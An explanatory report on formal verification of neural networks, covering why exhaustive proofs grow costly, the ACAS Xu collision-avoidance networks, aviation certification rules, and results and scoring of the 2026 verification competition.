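# When auditors accept incomplete verification because exhaustive checks are unaffordable

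## What a guarantee is and why its cost can explode

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as required in every case that a written statement covers. Engineers have long applied it to chips and software, and over the past decade researchers have extended it to neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind most current AI. The alternative is testing, in which a tester runs the system on some cases and infers how it will behave on the rest, though that inference can be wrong.

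An auditor, meaning anyone who checks an AI system on behalf of people who rely on it, would prefer proof, but how much can be proved varies greatly between systems. An auditor can prove several safety properties of a network of a few hundred artificial neurons that advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. With an image classifier, the auditor may prove something about some images and only test the others. With a large language model, the auditor can run thousands of tests and still certify nothing about a conversation nobody has tried. The usual explanation is the price of computing, since the work needed for an exhaustive proof can grow exponentially with the size of the network. How far does that explanation hold, and what do auditors get when they settle for less than a proof?

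### Specifications, verdicts and counterexamples

Every proof starts from a specification, which states exactly what property is to be proved and for which inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the format used in an annual contest between verification tools, in which a pre-condition defines a set of inputs and a post-condition states what the outputs must satisfy. A common example is local robustness, which could require that a network's classification of one image of a handwritten digit stay the same whenever each pixel changes by no more than some small amount. A single counterexample, an input that meets the pre-condition but breaks the post-condition, refutes the property.

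A method is sound if its verdict "proved" is never wrong, given its stated assumptions. A complete verifier is sound and, given enough time, always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. An incomplete verifier is also sound, but it may return "unknown". As *FAME* (2026) explains, such a verifier computes a set that is certain to contain all the network's real outputs and usually contains some impossible ones too. If the whole set satisfies the requirement, so does the network. If it does not, the violation may come from real outputs or only from impossible ones, and the tool returns "unknown" because it cannot determine which.

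In ordinary speech, unlike in formal verification, an "incomplete" check is one that someone did not finish. Testing and audit sampling are incomplete in this ordinary sense, and a better name for them is partial checks. Suppose an incomplete verifier returns "proved" for 60 images out of 100. Those 60 results hold for every permitted change to every pixel, and the other 40 images remain undecided. Now suppose a tester tries a thousand changes on each of the 100 images and finds no error. The tester has covered all the images but proved robustness for none, because the next change might cause an error. Sälzer and Lange (2022) draw the same distinction in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, where they observe that neither testing nor simulated attack can guarantee the absence of errors. With random sampling, a partial check can bound a failure rate with stated confidence, but that is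 weaker than a proof. If an auditor reports "incomplete verification" without saying which kind, readers cannot tell whether anything was proved.

Soundness is a property of a method on paper, so an auditor who accepts a verdict of "proved" is also trusting the program that produced it. Many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, but computers run networks in rounded arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues warn that a counterexample very close to the edge of a property may no longer be one if the details of execution change. Tools also contain mistakes. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports a trial in which eight general software verifiers had 900 seconds for each of 912 problems. Most runs ended without a verdict, and 225 of the 1,018 definite verdicts were wrong.

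The two definite verdicts also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out that anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A proof that no counterexample exists has to account for every case. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that such a proof from Marabou, a widely used verifier, could be exponentially large in the number of neurons. An auditor can therefore confirm a failure reported by a developer in moments, but may need a great deal of memory and machine time to confirm a reported success.

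### A network with two neurons

Most of this research concerns networks built from rectified linear unit (ReLU) neurons. A ReLU neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum, z, if it is positive, and zero otherwise. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

Let x be any number from −1 to 1, and let a network compute

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The property to prove is y ≤ 1, which is true because y is the absolute value of x. A verifier, however, works through the arithmetic neuron by neuron. The method that takes the least computation is interval bounds, which keep only the lowest and highest value each quantity can take. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, and adding them gives y ≤ 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1, so the verifier returns "unknown". Interval bounds don't record that both neurons read the same x, which means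 their outputs can never both be 1.

Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. For x between 0 and 1, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1, so the two cases together prove the property.

The bound y ≤ 1 can also be proved without a split. A linear relaxation replaces the bent graph of the ReLU function with a straight-edged region that contains it. On the interval from −1 to 1, the tightest such region is a triangle, and *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) gives its upper edge as ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2. By symmetry, ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels x and gives y ≤ 1.

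On a slightly larger network, the triangle's bound is too loose as well. Take three inputs a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and add up the absolute differences |a − b| + |b − c| + |a − c|, using two ReLU neurons for each difference as before. The sum is always twice the distance between the largest input and the smallest, so it never exceeds 2. Interval bounds give an upper limit of 6, and the triangle gives 3 because at a = b = c = ½ it allows each of the six neurons an output of ½ when the true output is zero. To prove the bound of 2, the verifier has to split the problem into cases according to which input is larger in each pair.

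If k neurons can each be on or off across the permitted inputs, there are up to 2^k cases. Within each case, every neuron is either linear or zero, so the whole network is linear and standard methods can check it quickly, but there can be too many cases to check. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each, which gives up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, cases per network.

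### Branch and bound

Modern verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quickly computed bounds with splitting, instead of listing the cases one by one. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) set out the procedure in general form. To prove y ≤ 1, the verifier keeps a list of regions, which at the start holds only the full set of permitted inputs. It takes a region from the list and quickly computes an upper bound on y there. If the bound is at most 1, it discards the region. Otherwise it tries some inputs from the region, and if one of them gives y above 1, it has a counterexample and stops. If none does, it splits the region in two, either by dividing the range of an input or by fixing one neuron as on or off, and adds both halves to the list. If the list becomes empty, the property holds.

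The bounds tighten as the regions shrink, so splitting can turn an incomplete method into a complete one, as *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2019) showed that earlier verifiers were special cases of branch and bound. α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, still uses this approach and computes the bounds on graphics processors. The amount of computation depends on how early the verifier can rule out regions. A good bound near the top of the search removes an enormous number of cases at once. With poor bounds, the number of regions keeps doubling, and *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially, though pruning and rules of thumb about where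 to split limit the growth. A tool that never splits avoids that growth but returns more "unknown" verdicts.

Nobody expects a cleverer method to avoid exponential growth every time, and the three-input example shows why. If the inputs are drawn as points and the differences as lines between them, the largest value of the sum equals the largest number of lines that one can cut by dividing the points into two groups. For a triangle, that number is 2. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, notes that the same holds for any number of points and any pattern of lines. Finding the largest cut is a classic hard problem, and a verifier that could always bound such sums exactly and quickly would solve it too. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that if the lines can have positive and negative weights,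 even deciding whether the output ever rises above zero is hard.

Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the search for a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case, and a fast method for one of these problems would yield a fast method for all. The argument starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) equals 1 if any of the three conditions holds and 0 if none does. A network can add up these expressions for all the clauses, so its output can reach the number of clauses exactly when the list has a solution. Sälzer and Lange later found and repaired gaps in the argument, including a missing limit on how many digits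 a counterexample might have. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) records that the opposite question, whether the property holds for every input, is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete.

Making a network shallow or narrow does not make verification much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays hard with one hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves it hard for deep networks with a single input and only four neurons in each layer. A network with ℓ layers, d inputs and at most n neurons in each hidden layer can have on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under a standard assumption about 3-SAT, going through these pieces one by one is essentially the best possible method in the worst case. Capping the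 total number of ReLU neurons does help. Sälzer and Lange show that with the cap fixed, the time grows only polynomially with everything else.

### The limit on cheap bounds

Splitting takes a lot of computation, but better bounds might make it unnecessary. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested this in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* for the large family of methods that relax each layer separately. For ReLU networks, none of these methods can give tighter bounds than the triangle relaxation applied to every neuron and solved exactly. The team computed that optimum directly, using more than 22 years of processor time spread over a cluster of 1,000 machines.

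The researchers measured robust error, the share of test images that a network gets wrong under at least one permitted change to the pixels. An attack that finds such changes gives a lower bound on robust error, and a verifier that rules them out gives an upper bound. The table shows three networks that read handwritten digits, all the same size, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. The exact solver had a time limit of one hour.

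| How the network was trained | Permitted change per pixel | Lower bound from attack | Range left by exact solver | Upper bound from best layer-by-layer relaxation | Upper bound from fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the verifier | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% (exact) | 17.24% | 18.32% |

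In the first two rows, the best possible relaxation of this kind improves on the fast one by about ten percentage points and still leaves a gap of more than forty. An auditor with only these tools would know only that the robust error of the normally trained network lies between a fifth and two thirds. In the third row the gap nearly closes because the network, though no smaller, was trained to be easy to verify. How hard a guarantee is to obtain therefore depends on how the developer built the network as well as on its size, and the developer can make it easier before an audit.

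Researchers have since found ways past this limit. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time, and other methods relax several neurons jointly. But the same paper notes that computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest joint relaxation of all the neurons in each layer is incomplete, and that its error can be arbitrarily large. They offer two remedies. One is to divide the inputs into pieces, which is splitting again, and the other is to add neurons to the network so that it computes the same function in a form the relaxation can bound exactly.

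### What the worst case leaves open

NP-completeness describes the hardest instances that anyone could construct, so an auditor cannot infer from it how often such instances will occur. Katz and colleagues expected poor worst-case performance but found reasonable performance on the aircraft networks, because their search could ignore many of the neurons. Similarly, the six neurons in the three-input example have 64 conceivable on-off combinations, but apart from ties only six occur, one for each ordering of a, b and c.

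Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found this to be typical. They proved that the average number of on-off patterns in a randomly initialised network of any depth is at most roughly the number of neurons raised to the power of the number of inputs. Their experiments suggest that training changes the count little. On a two-dimensional slice of the input space, a network with three layers of 20 neurons had about 60²/2, or 1,800, patterns. Geometry alone limits such a slice only to about 9 million patterns, because 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 regions, and each of the two later layers can cut every region into at most 211 again. The bound is useful for networks with few inputs, such as controllers that read a handful of sensors. It is much less useful to an auditor of image classifiers, because the number of inputs is the exponent,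 and when inputs outnumber neurons the bound returns to 2 to the power of the number of neurons.

Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not always make hard instances easy, so their difficulty does not always depend on precisely tuned weights. Under a standard assumption, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on average for every starting network, even after every weight is randomly changed by a small amount. Soltanalian adds that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard to verify. The time needed to verify them therefore has to be measured for each class of network.

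### Three reasons for lacking a guarantee

An auditor may lack a proof because none can exist, because producing one would take too many resources, or because nobody has been able to write down what to prove. Each of these problems calls for a different response, but the phrase "verification is intractable" tends to hide which one the auditor faces.

Strict impossibility arises with programs that may run forever. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who must decide from the code alone whether a program will ever perform a forbidden action. Suppose a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote. A program's safety can similarly be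 made to depend on whether any other computation ever stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can decide that for all computations. Watching a program run will eventually expose any violation, but no system of machine-checkable evidence can clear every safe program without also clearing some unsafe ones.

This result rules out a method that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to prove safe. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction comes from adversarially constructed cases and is not typical. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) concludes that developers should build systems with guarantees from the start, because nobody can count on certifying an arbitrary system afterwards. An ordinary feed-forward network avoids the problem because it finishes after a fixed number of steps. *Iterated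 Narrow Networks* proves that the question becomes undecidable when a small network runs in a loop with no limit on the number of rounds. A time limit makes it decidable again, but Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right must, on some programs, run for nearly as long as the limit allows.

Expense is the obstacle implied by this report's title, and the only one of the three that money can reduce. Faster hardware, tighter bounds, smaller networks, and training that makes networks easier to verify all lower it, but they don't help an auditor who has no specification.

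*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) uses the standard example of an image classifier. The classifier is correct if it recognises dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but proving this would require a mathematical definition of the pictures that show a dog, and anyone who had that definition would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore substitute properties that they can write down, such as local robustness, for correctness. These properties don't guarantee correctness, since a classifier that labels every picture "dog" is perfectly robust but gets every cat wrong. More ambitious requirements are harder to specify. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that a suitable target for an AI system's values is hard to specify, even before considering computation.

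None of the three obstacles applies to the aircraft networks. They run for a fixed number of steps, their engineers can state useful properties as inequalities over five inputs, and verifying them takes a manageable amount of computation. For a large image classifier, someone can write the robustness property, but proving it takes too much computation. A chat assistant that is supposed to be harmless has no specification for a verifier to check, so more computation would not help. If it also acts through programs of its own with no fixed limit on their running time, an auditor may face all three obstacles at once.

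## Aircraft networks small enough to prove

Large airliners worldwide carry a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) is a newer family of such systems, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu advises whether to turn, in which direction and how sharply. Irfan, Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS X systems base their decisions on large tables of numbers. The ACAS Xu table took up more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate it. Their early prototype had 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes, and it has become a standard test case for verification tools.

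Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Six layers with 300 ReLU neurons in total turn these into five scores, one for each possible advisory. One advisory is "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can keep its course, and the other four are weak and strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among the 45 networks based on the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers rounded to one of nine values.

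Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that simulation could not prove the networks safe, because their inputs vary continuously and a fault could lie between any two simulated encounters.

### Ten properties and their price in 2017

Katz and colleagues listed ten properties the networks should have. One is that the network should advise a strong right turn when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. To check this, their verifier, Reluplex, searched the whole region of such encounters for an input at which some other advisory scores as low as "strong right" or lower. After 5.4 hours, it established that there is none.

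Another property requires that, when the vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was a weak left turn, the network either continue the weak left turn or report that the aircraft is clear of conflict. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for which the network did neither, and its output differed from the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team expected retraining to fix it.

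The table gives the 2017 results for these two properties and four others. The times exclude runs that ended without a verdict.

| Required behaviour | Networks checked | Result | Total machine time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold when the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 undecided | 4.6 days |
| The network never reports "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 for each property | All proved | 11.3 hours |
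| The network advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5.4 hours |
| The network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | Undecided | No verdict |
| The network continues a weak left turn or reports "clear of conflict" when vertical separation is large | 1 | Violated | 11.1 hours |

Across all ten properties, Reluplex decided 166 of 171 queries in about ten days of machine time. The longest single proof took 50 hours. These times are long for such small networks, but Reluplex split a problem in two only about three million times across all 166 decided queries, while a single network could in theory have 2^300 on-off combinations.

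Reluplex managed this by putting off splits for as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for solving linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the sum going in and one for the value coming out, and temporarily allows them to be inconsistent. It repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits on a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on each neuron's input. Once those bounds show that the input is always positive or always negative, Reluplex can fix the neuron as on or off without a split. The team often found that after splitting on about 10% of the neurons, the bounds were tight enough to fix all the rest.

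General-purpose solvers could not do this. On eight simple queries, with a four-hour limit for each, the best of them solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds.

The time a proof took also depended on how much of the input space the property covered. Katz and colleagues tested the local robustness of one network. Around one input point, the proof took 6 seconds when each input could move by up to 0.01 and four hours when each could move by up to 0.1. Around another point, a movement of 0.05 was enough to change the advisory. The team also tried to prove robustness at every input at once. This requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of neurons, and it worked only on small networks.

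### Why the price fell

The 2026 verification competition used the same ten properties with a limit of 116 seconds per query. It checked the first four on all 45 networks, which brought the total to 186 queries. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools resolved all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Reluplex had needed an average of more than two and a half hours per network to prove that "clear of conflict" scores below its threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. PyRAT, one of the three tools, did this in less than three seconds on each of the 45 networks.

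The new results also settle the five queries that Reluplex left undecided. Four of the properties hold, but the fifth, that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, is false. An auditor in 2017 who treated undecided properties as probably fine would have been wrong about one of the five.

Much of the improvement came from better bounds. An early successor to Reluplex tracked how each neuron's value depends on the network's inputs, which plain interval bounds do not record. It ran about 200 times faster on average. On an ordinary eight-core machine, it took less than four hours to decide a property that Reluplex had failed to decide in more than five days. Because the networks have only five inputs, it also helps to split the input ranges instead of the neurons, as PyRAT does on small networks.

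Modern tools also look for a counterexample before they attempt a proof. One of the ten properties requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scored advisory when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex took an average of 39 minutes to find each violation of this property. α,β-CROWN, another of the three tools, usually finds one in about a third of a second.

Faster hardware helped, since all three tools that decided every query used graphics processors, but it was not essential. On ordinary processors, nnenum decided 183 of the 186 queries, though the organisers penalised it for one further answer. SuperSimple, an intentionally minimal tool, searches for a counterexample, then tries two methods of computing bounds, and never splits. It decided 92 queries, so about half of this benchmark no longer needs splitting, the step that makes the worst case exponential.

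### What aviation authorities accept

Computing time is therefore no longer a serious obstacle to proving properties of this kind. Whether a proof helps get a network approved for flight depends on the rules for airborne software. The main standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011 and which European authorities recognise as ED-12C. It assigns software to one of five levels by the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. At higher levels, the developer must meet more objectives and test the code more thoroughly.

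| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, showing that it can change a decision on its own |
| B | Hazardous, such as fatal injury to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No coverage target |
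| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No coverage target |

A supplement from the same year, DO-333, lets developers use formal methods for some of this evidence. A proof can replace certain reviews and tests if the developer states the property in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justifies both the soundness of the method and every assumption. Developers must still run some tests on the real computer, because a proof about a model of the software cannot show that the hardware runs it correctly. If a tool's result replaces a test and nobody checks that result separately, the tool must go through a qualification process.

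The 2017 proofs would have had trouble meeting these conditions. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored its equations from the originals if the error grew too large. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this increased confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness, which DO-333 requires a developer to justify.

DO-178C suits neural networks poorly for a more basic reason. Its coverage targets were designed for code that engineers write to meet requirements, where code that no test reaches indicates a missing test or an unwanted function. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, and a handful of tests can exercise every line. The network's behavior depends on its weights, which come from training, and nobody can trace each weight to a requirement. A developer could therefore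 reach full coverage and learn almost nothing about when the network advises a left turn.

### The Collins bearing network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an additional framework for this problem, called "learning assurance", which covers the data and training as well as the finished model. In 2023, EASA and the equipment manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), a study of whether formal methods could supply part of the evidence.

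The study's test case was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, so that ground crews can plan maintenance. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the study, the partners used formal methods and statistical techniques to examine the quality of the data, the stability and robustness of the model, and whether it behaved as intended.

Collins also submitted three networks of this kind to the verification competition, and Ladner and colleagues describe the properties in more detail. The networks read 400 to 800 sensor values from a window of time and return a single number, the remaining life. The properties are of three kinds:

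- Robustness properties start from a recorded set of readings and let between 2 and 16 of them change by 5% to 40%. The estimate must not change too much.
- Monotonicity properties require the estimate to move in only one direction as a reading rises, and they allow shifts of 5% to 20%. If the shift signals more wear, for example, the estimated life should not go up.
- Range properties are "if-then" rules. If the inputs lie within given ranges, the estimate must lie within an expected range too.

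In 2026, seven tools each decided all 62 queries about these networks, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17. The time limits added up to six hours for the whole set, or just under six minutes per query on average. The published totals do not break down the verdicts by kind of property. They also come from newer tools than those of 2023, and EASA's summary gives no running times or proof counts for the original study. Still, the 2026 results show that an auditor could now check such properties in an afternoon.

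The largest of these networks has 262,000 parameters, about 20 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. Verifying its robustness properties is still feasible, partly because at most 16 inputs vary at once while hundreds stay fixed. The proofs would not apply if noise affected every sensor together. EASA names scalability as the main open problem and calls for more research on models with many inputs. A bearing sensor may never be wrong by 40%, so an engineer has to decide how large an error is realistic before using any of the 17 violations to judge the network.

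### Proof as an option

EASA does not require a formal proof. Its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work together with them (Level 2). The guidance sets objectives, such as showing that a trained model is robust, and lets the applicant choose the tools. In slides on the Collins study, Cofer (2023) lists formal methods as a proposed "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives, which would make them one accepted route among others. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* comes from a project that the agency launched in 2022, within the EU's Horizon Europe programme, to recommend methods and tools for meeting the requirements on machine learning.

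EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, for public comment on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, with acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA states in its description of the rulemaking task that the work builds on the Level 1 and 2 guidance and responds to the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general framework to the separate areas of aviation.

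EASA's acceptable means of compliance are not binding, so an applicant can follow them or show by another method that the product meets the requirement. A proof can therefore help satisfy the regulator, but an applicant who prefers extensive testing can argue for that instead. If an auditor receives no proof for a network the size of ACAS Xu's, the most likely reason is that no rule required one.

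### Outside the network

Every property described so far relates one network's inputs to its outputs. The inputs include sensor estimates of the intruder's distance, direction and speed. If those estimates are wrong, the network may give the correct advisory for its inputs, and the aircraft may still turn the wrong way, even though the proof remains valid. The proofs also don't cover the software that chooses among the 45 networks, or the rounding of time to nine values that this choice depends on.

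The ten properties also don't cover what happens after an advisory. A turn changes the geometry of the encounter, which changes the inputs and may change which network is in use. Each advisory in a sequence could look reasonable while the two aircraft continue to converge. To rule out a collision, a verifier has to combine the networks with a model of how both aircraft move, which requires assumptions about how quickly a remote pilot or autopilot responds and what the intruder does. Katz and colleagues suggested this as future work, and other researchers have since extended the benchmark with ten properties that also cover the aircraft's motion. Such proofs come closer to what passengers and regulators care about, but they depend on more assumptions that could be wrong.

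The original ten properties may also be the wrong ones, or too few. Six of them apply to a single network each, so the proof that an intruder approaching from the left triggers a strong right turn covers only one of the 45 networks. The property that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advisory for a distant, slow intruder failed on 35 of the 36 networks the team tested in 2017. The fault was in the specification. The team judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory, which can mean continuing a turn when the intruder is far away.

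Properties that nobody thought to write down are harder to handle. In 2026 the competition included 50 new monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50. Ladner and colleagues do not describe these queries, so readers cannot tell from the results whether any of the failures would matter in flight. Each counterexample took at most a few minutes to find, but deciding what it means requires someone who understands collision avoidance.

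## What the neural network verification competition can and cannot decide

The aircraft networks are now among the easier entries in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), where research groups have compared their tools every year since 2020. In 2026, 13 tools competed on 30 sets of problems from fields including power grids, malware detection and road signs. The contest is the broadest public record of what verifiers can prove on a fixed budget. The winner decided about 94% of the problems in the main track, but that figure depends heavily on how researchers chose the problems and how the organisers detect wrong answers.

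### How the contest works

Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The researchers who propose a set of problems also choose its time limits, which should total no more than six hours. As Ladner and colleagues explain, a set could contain six problems with an hour each, or 100 with 3.6 minutes each. Two of the 2026 sets exceeded the limit, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The time limits for the 3,373 problems in the main track total 132 hours, an average of a little over two minutes each.

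The organisers run every tool on machines rented from Amazon. Teams choose among three types that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no graphics processor. The other two have fewer virtual processors but include a graphics processor, and ten of the 13 tools ran on one of these. The bill grows as more teams enter more sets, so the organisers have published their evaluation software to let teams test on their own servers first.

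A correct "proved" or "violated" earns 10 points, and a wrong verdict loses 150 points. A tool scores zero if it returns "unknown", crashes or runs out of time, and faster answers earn no extra points. If a verdict is right with probability p, giving it earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average. This is positive only when p is above 93.75%, so a tool with a 90% chance of being right does better on average by returning "unknown".

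On a set of 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, nnenum got 6.0% of its definite verdicts wrong and finished with 310 points. NeuralSAT gave more correct verdicts, 963 against 841, but got 8.2% wrong and finished at −3,270, which the organisers count as zero. The penalty for wrong verdicts also decided first place on a set of 60 problems. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct verdicts and one wrong one, for 440 points, while Vibecheck gave only 53 verdicts, all correct, and won with 530. The scoring therefore favours a sound tool that often returns "unknown" over a more powerful one that sometimes errs.

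### Who decided what

The table shows the five highest-ranked tools in the main track and SuperSimple, the minimal tool that never splits a problem. The highest possible score was 2,400.

| Tool | Rank | Score | Proved | Violated | Problems without a correct verdict | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 6.2% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 7.9% | 0 |
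| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 20.6% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 21.8% | 94 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 41.0% | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 54.0% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also decided all 245 problems in six further sets outside the main track. It had won the year before too, against six other tools, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, record.

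The winner gave no correct verdict on 209 main-track problems, and 205 of these came from seven image-recognition sets. Those seven sets contain 957 problems, so it failed on more than a fifth of them. The other 17 sets cover small controllers, database software, power-grid models and some image networks with easier properties. Of their 2,416 problems, the winner left three undecided and got one wrong.

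SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and found 85% as many violations as the winner, but only 27% as many proofs. An auditor with modest equipment can therefore expect to find most of the violations the best tool would find, but would miss many of the proofs. The contest exaggerates this gap because the researchers behind several sets removed properties that were easy to prove.

Vibecheck came second although AI wrote most of it. Two researchers at Stony Brook University, one of them a contest organiser, built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. They call the tool "vibe-coded", which usually means that programmers describe what they want and let a model write the code. Vibecheck decided only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of published research. An older tool from the same university, nnenum, came eleventh with 58 wrong verdicts,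 though it ran without a graphics processor. Building a competitive verifier evidently now takes much less work. However, the contest's only evidence that Vibecheck is sound is that no rival refuted its proofs.

### How researchers choose the problems

The competition's problems are not a random sample of real uses, so the share left undecided does not estimate how often verification fails in practice. Nearly a third of the main track is 1,080 problems about sentence classifiers, which are networks with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. α,β-CROWN decided all of these problems. Excluding them raises the share of problems for which it gave no correct verdict from 6.2% to 9.1%.

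Some problem sets are harder than a random sample would be. The α,β-CROWN team proposed two sets based on collections of small photographs, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. It removed every image that a basic version of its own method could prove robust. It kept some images with known counterexamples, about 18% of the problems, to catch unsound tools. α,β-CROWN then left 20% of the CIFAR-100 problems undecided. The undecided share would be lower over all CIFAR-100 images, because the easy proofs would also count.

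Other choices make the contest easier. The CIFAR-100 set keeps only two of its four networks from 2022. The six-hour cap also leaves little room for long proofs. The team behind another set, CORA, deliberately set short limits because it notes that a single proof can take several days and considers that hard to justify. A property that takes a day to prove cannot count as solved in the contest, even if a day would be a reasonable time to spend verifying a medical device.

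Researchers can also make a network harder to verify without changing the function it computes. According to the proposal for a problem set called ReluSplitter, many existing problems have become too easy or too hard to separate modern tools. The program behind the set rewrites a network so that neurons that were always on or always off across the permitted inputs switch between the two. The two leading tools still decided all 120 problems in the set, but most of the others decided fewer than 80%.

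A set enters the main track if at least half of the participants vote for it. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 main sets, but this does not appear to have given its tool an advantage, since 147 of the tool's 209 failures came from those seven.

### Large networks, narrow properties

The largest network in the contest is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Each property concerns small changes to one photograph. Some allow a single pixel to change, and others allow all 150,528 input values to change at once. Ladner and colleagues do not say how far each value may move. Even if the allowed ranges were wide, the proofs would cover variations of at most 18 photographs, and an auditor could not infer anything certain about the other pictures that the network sorts into its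 1,000 categories.

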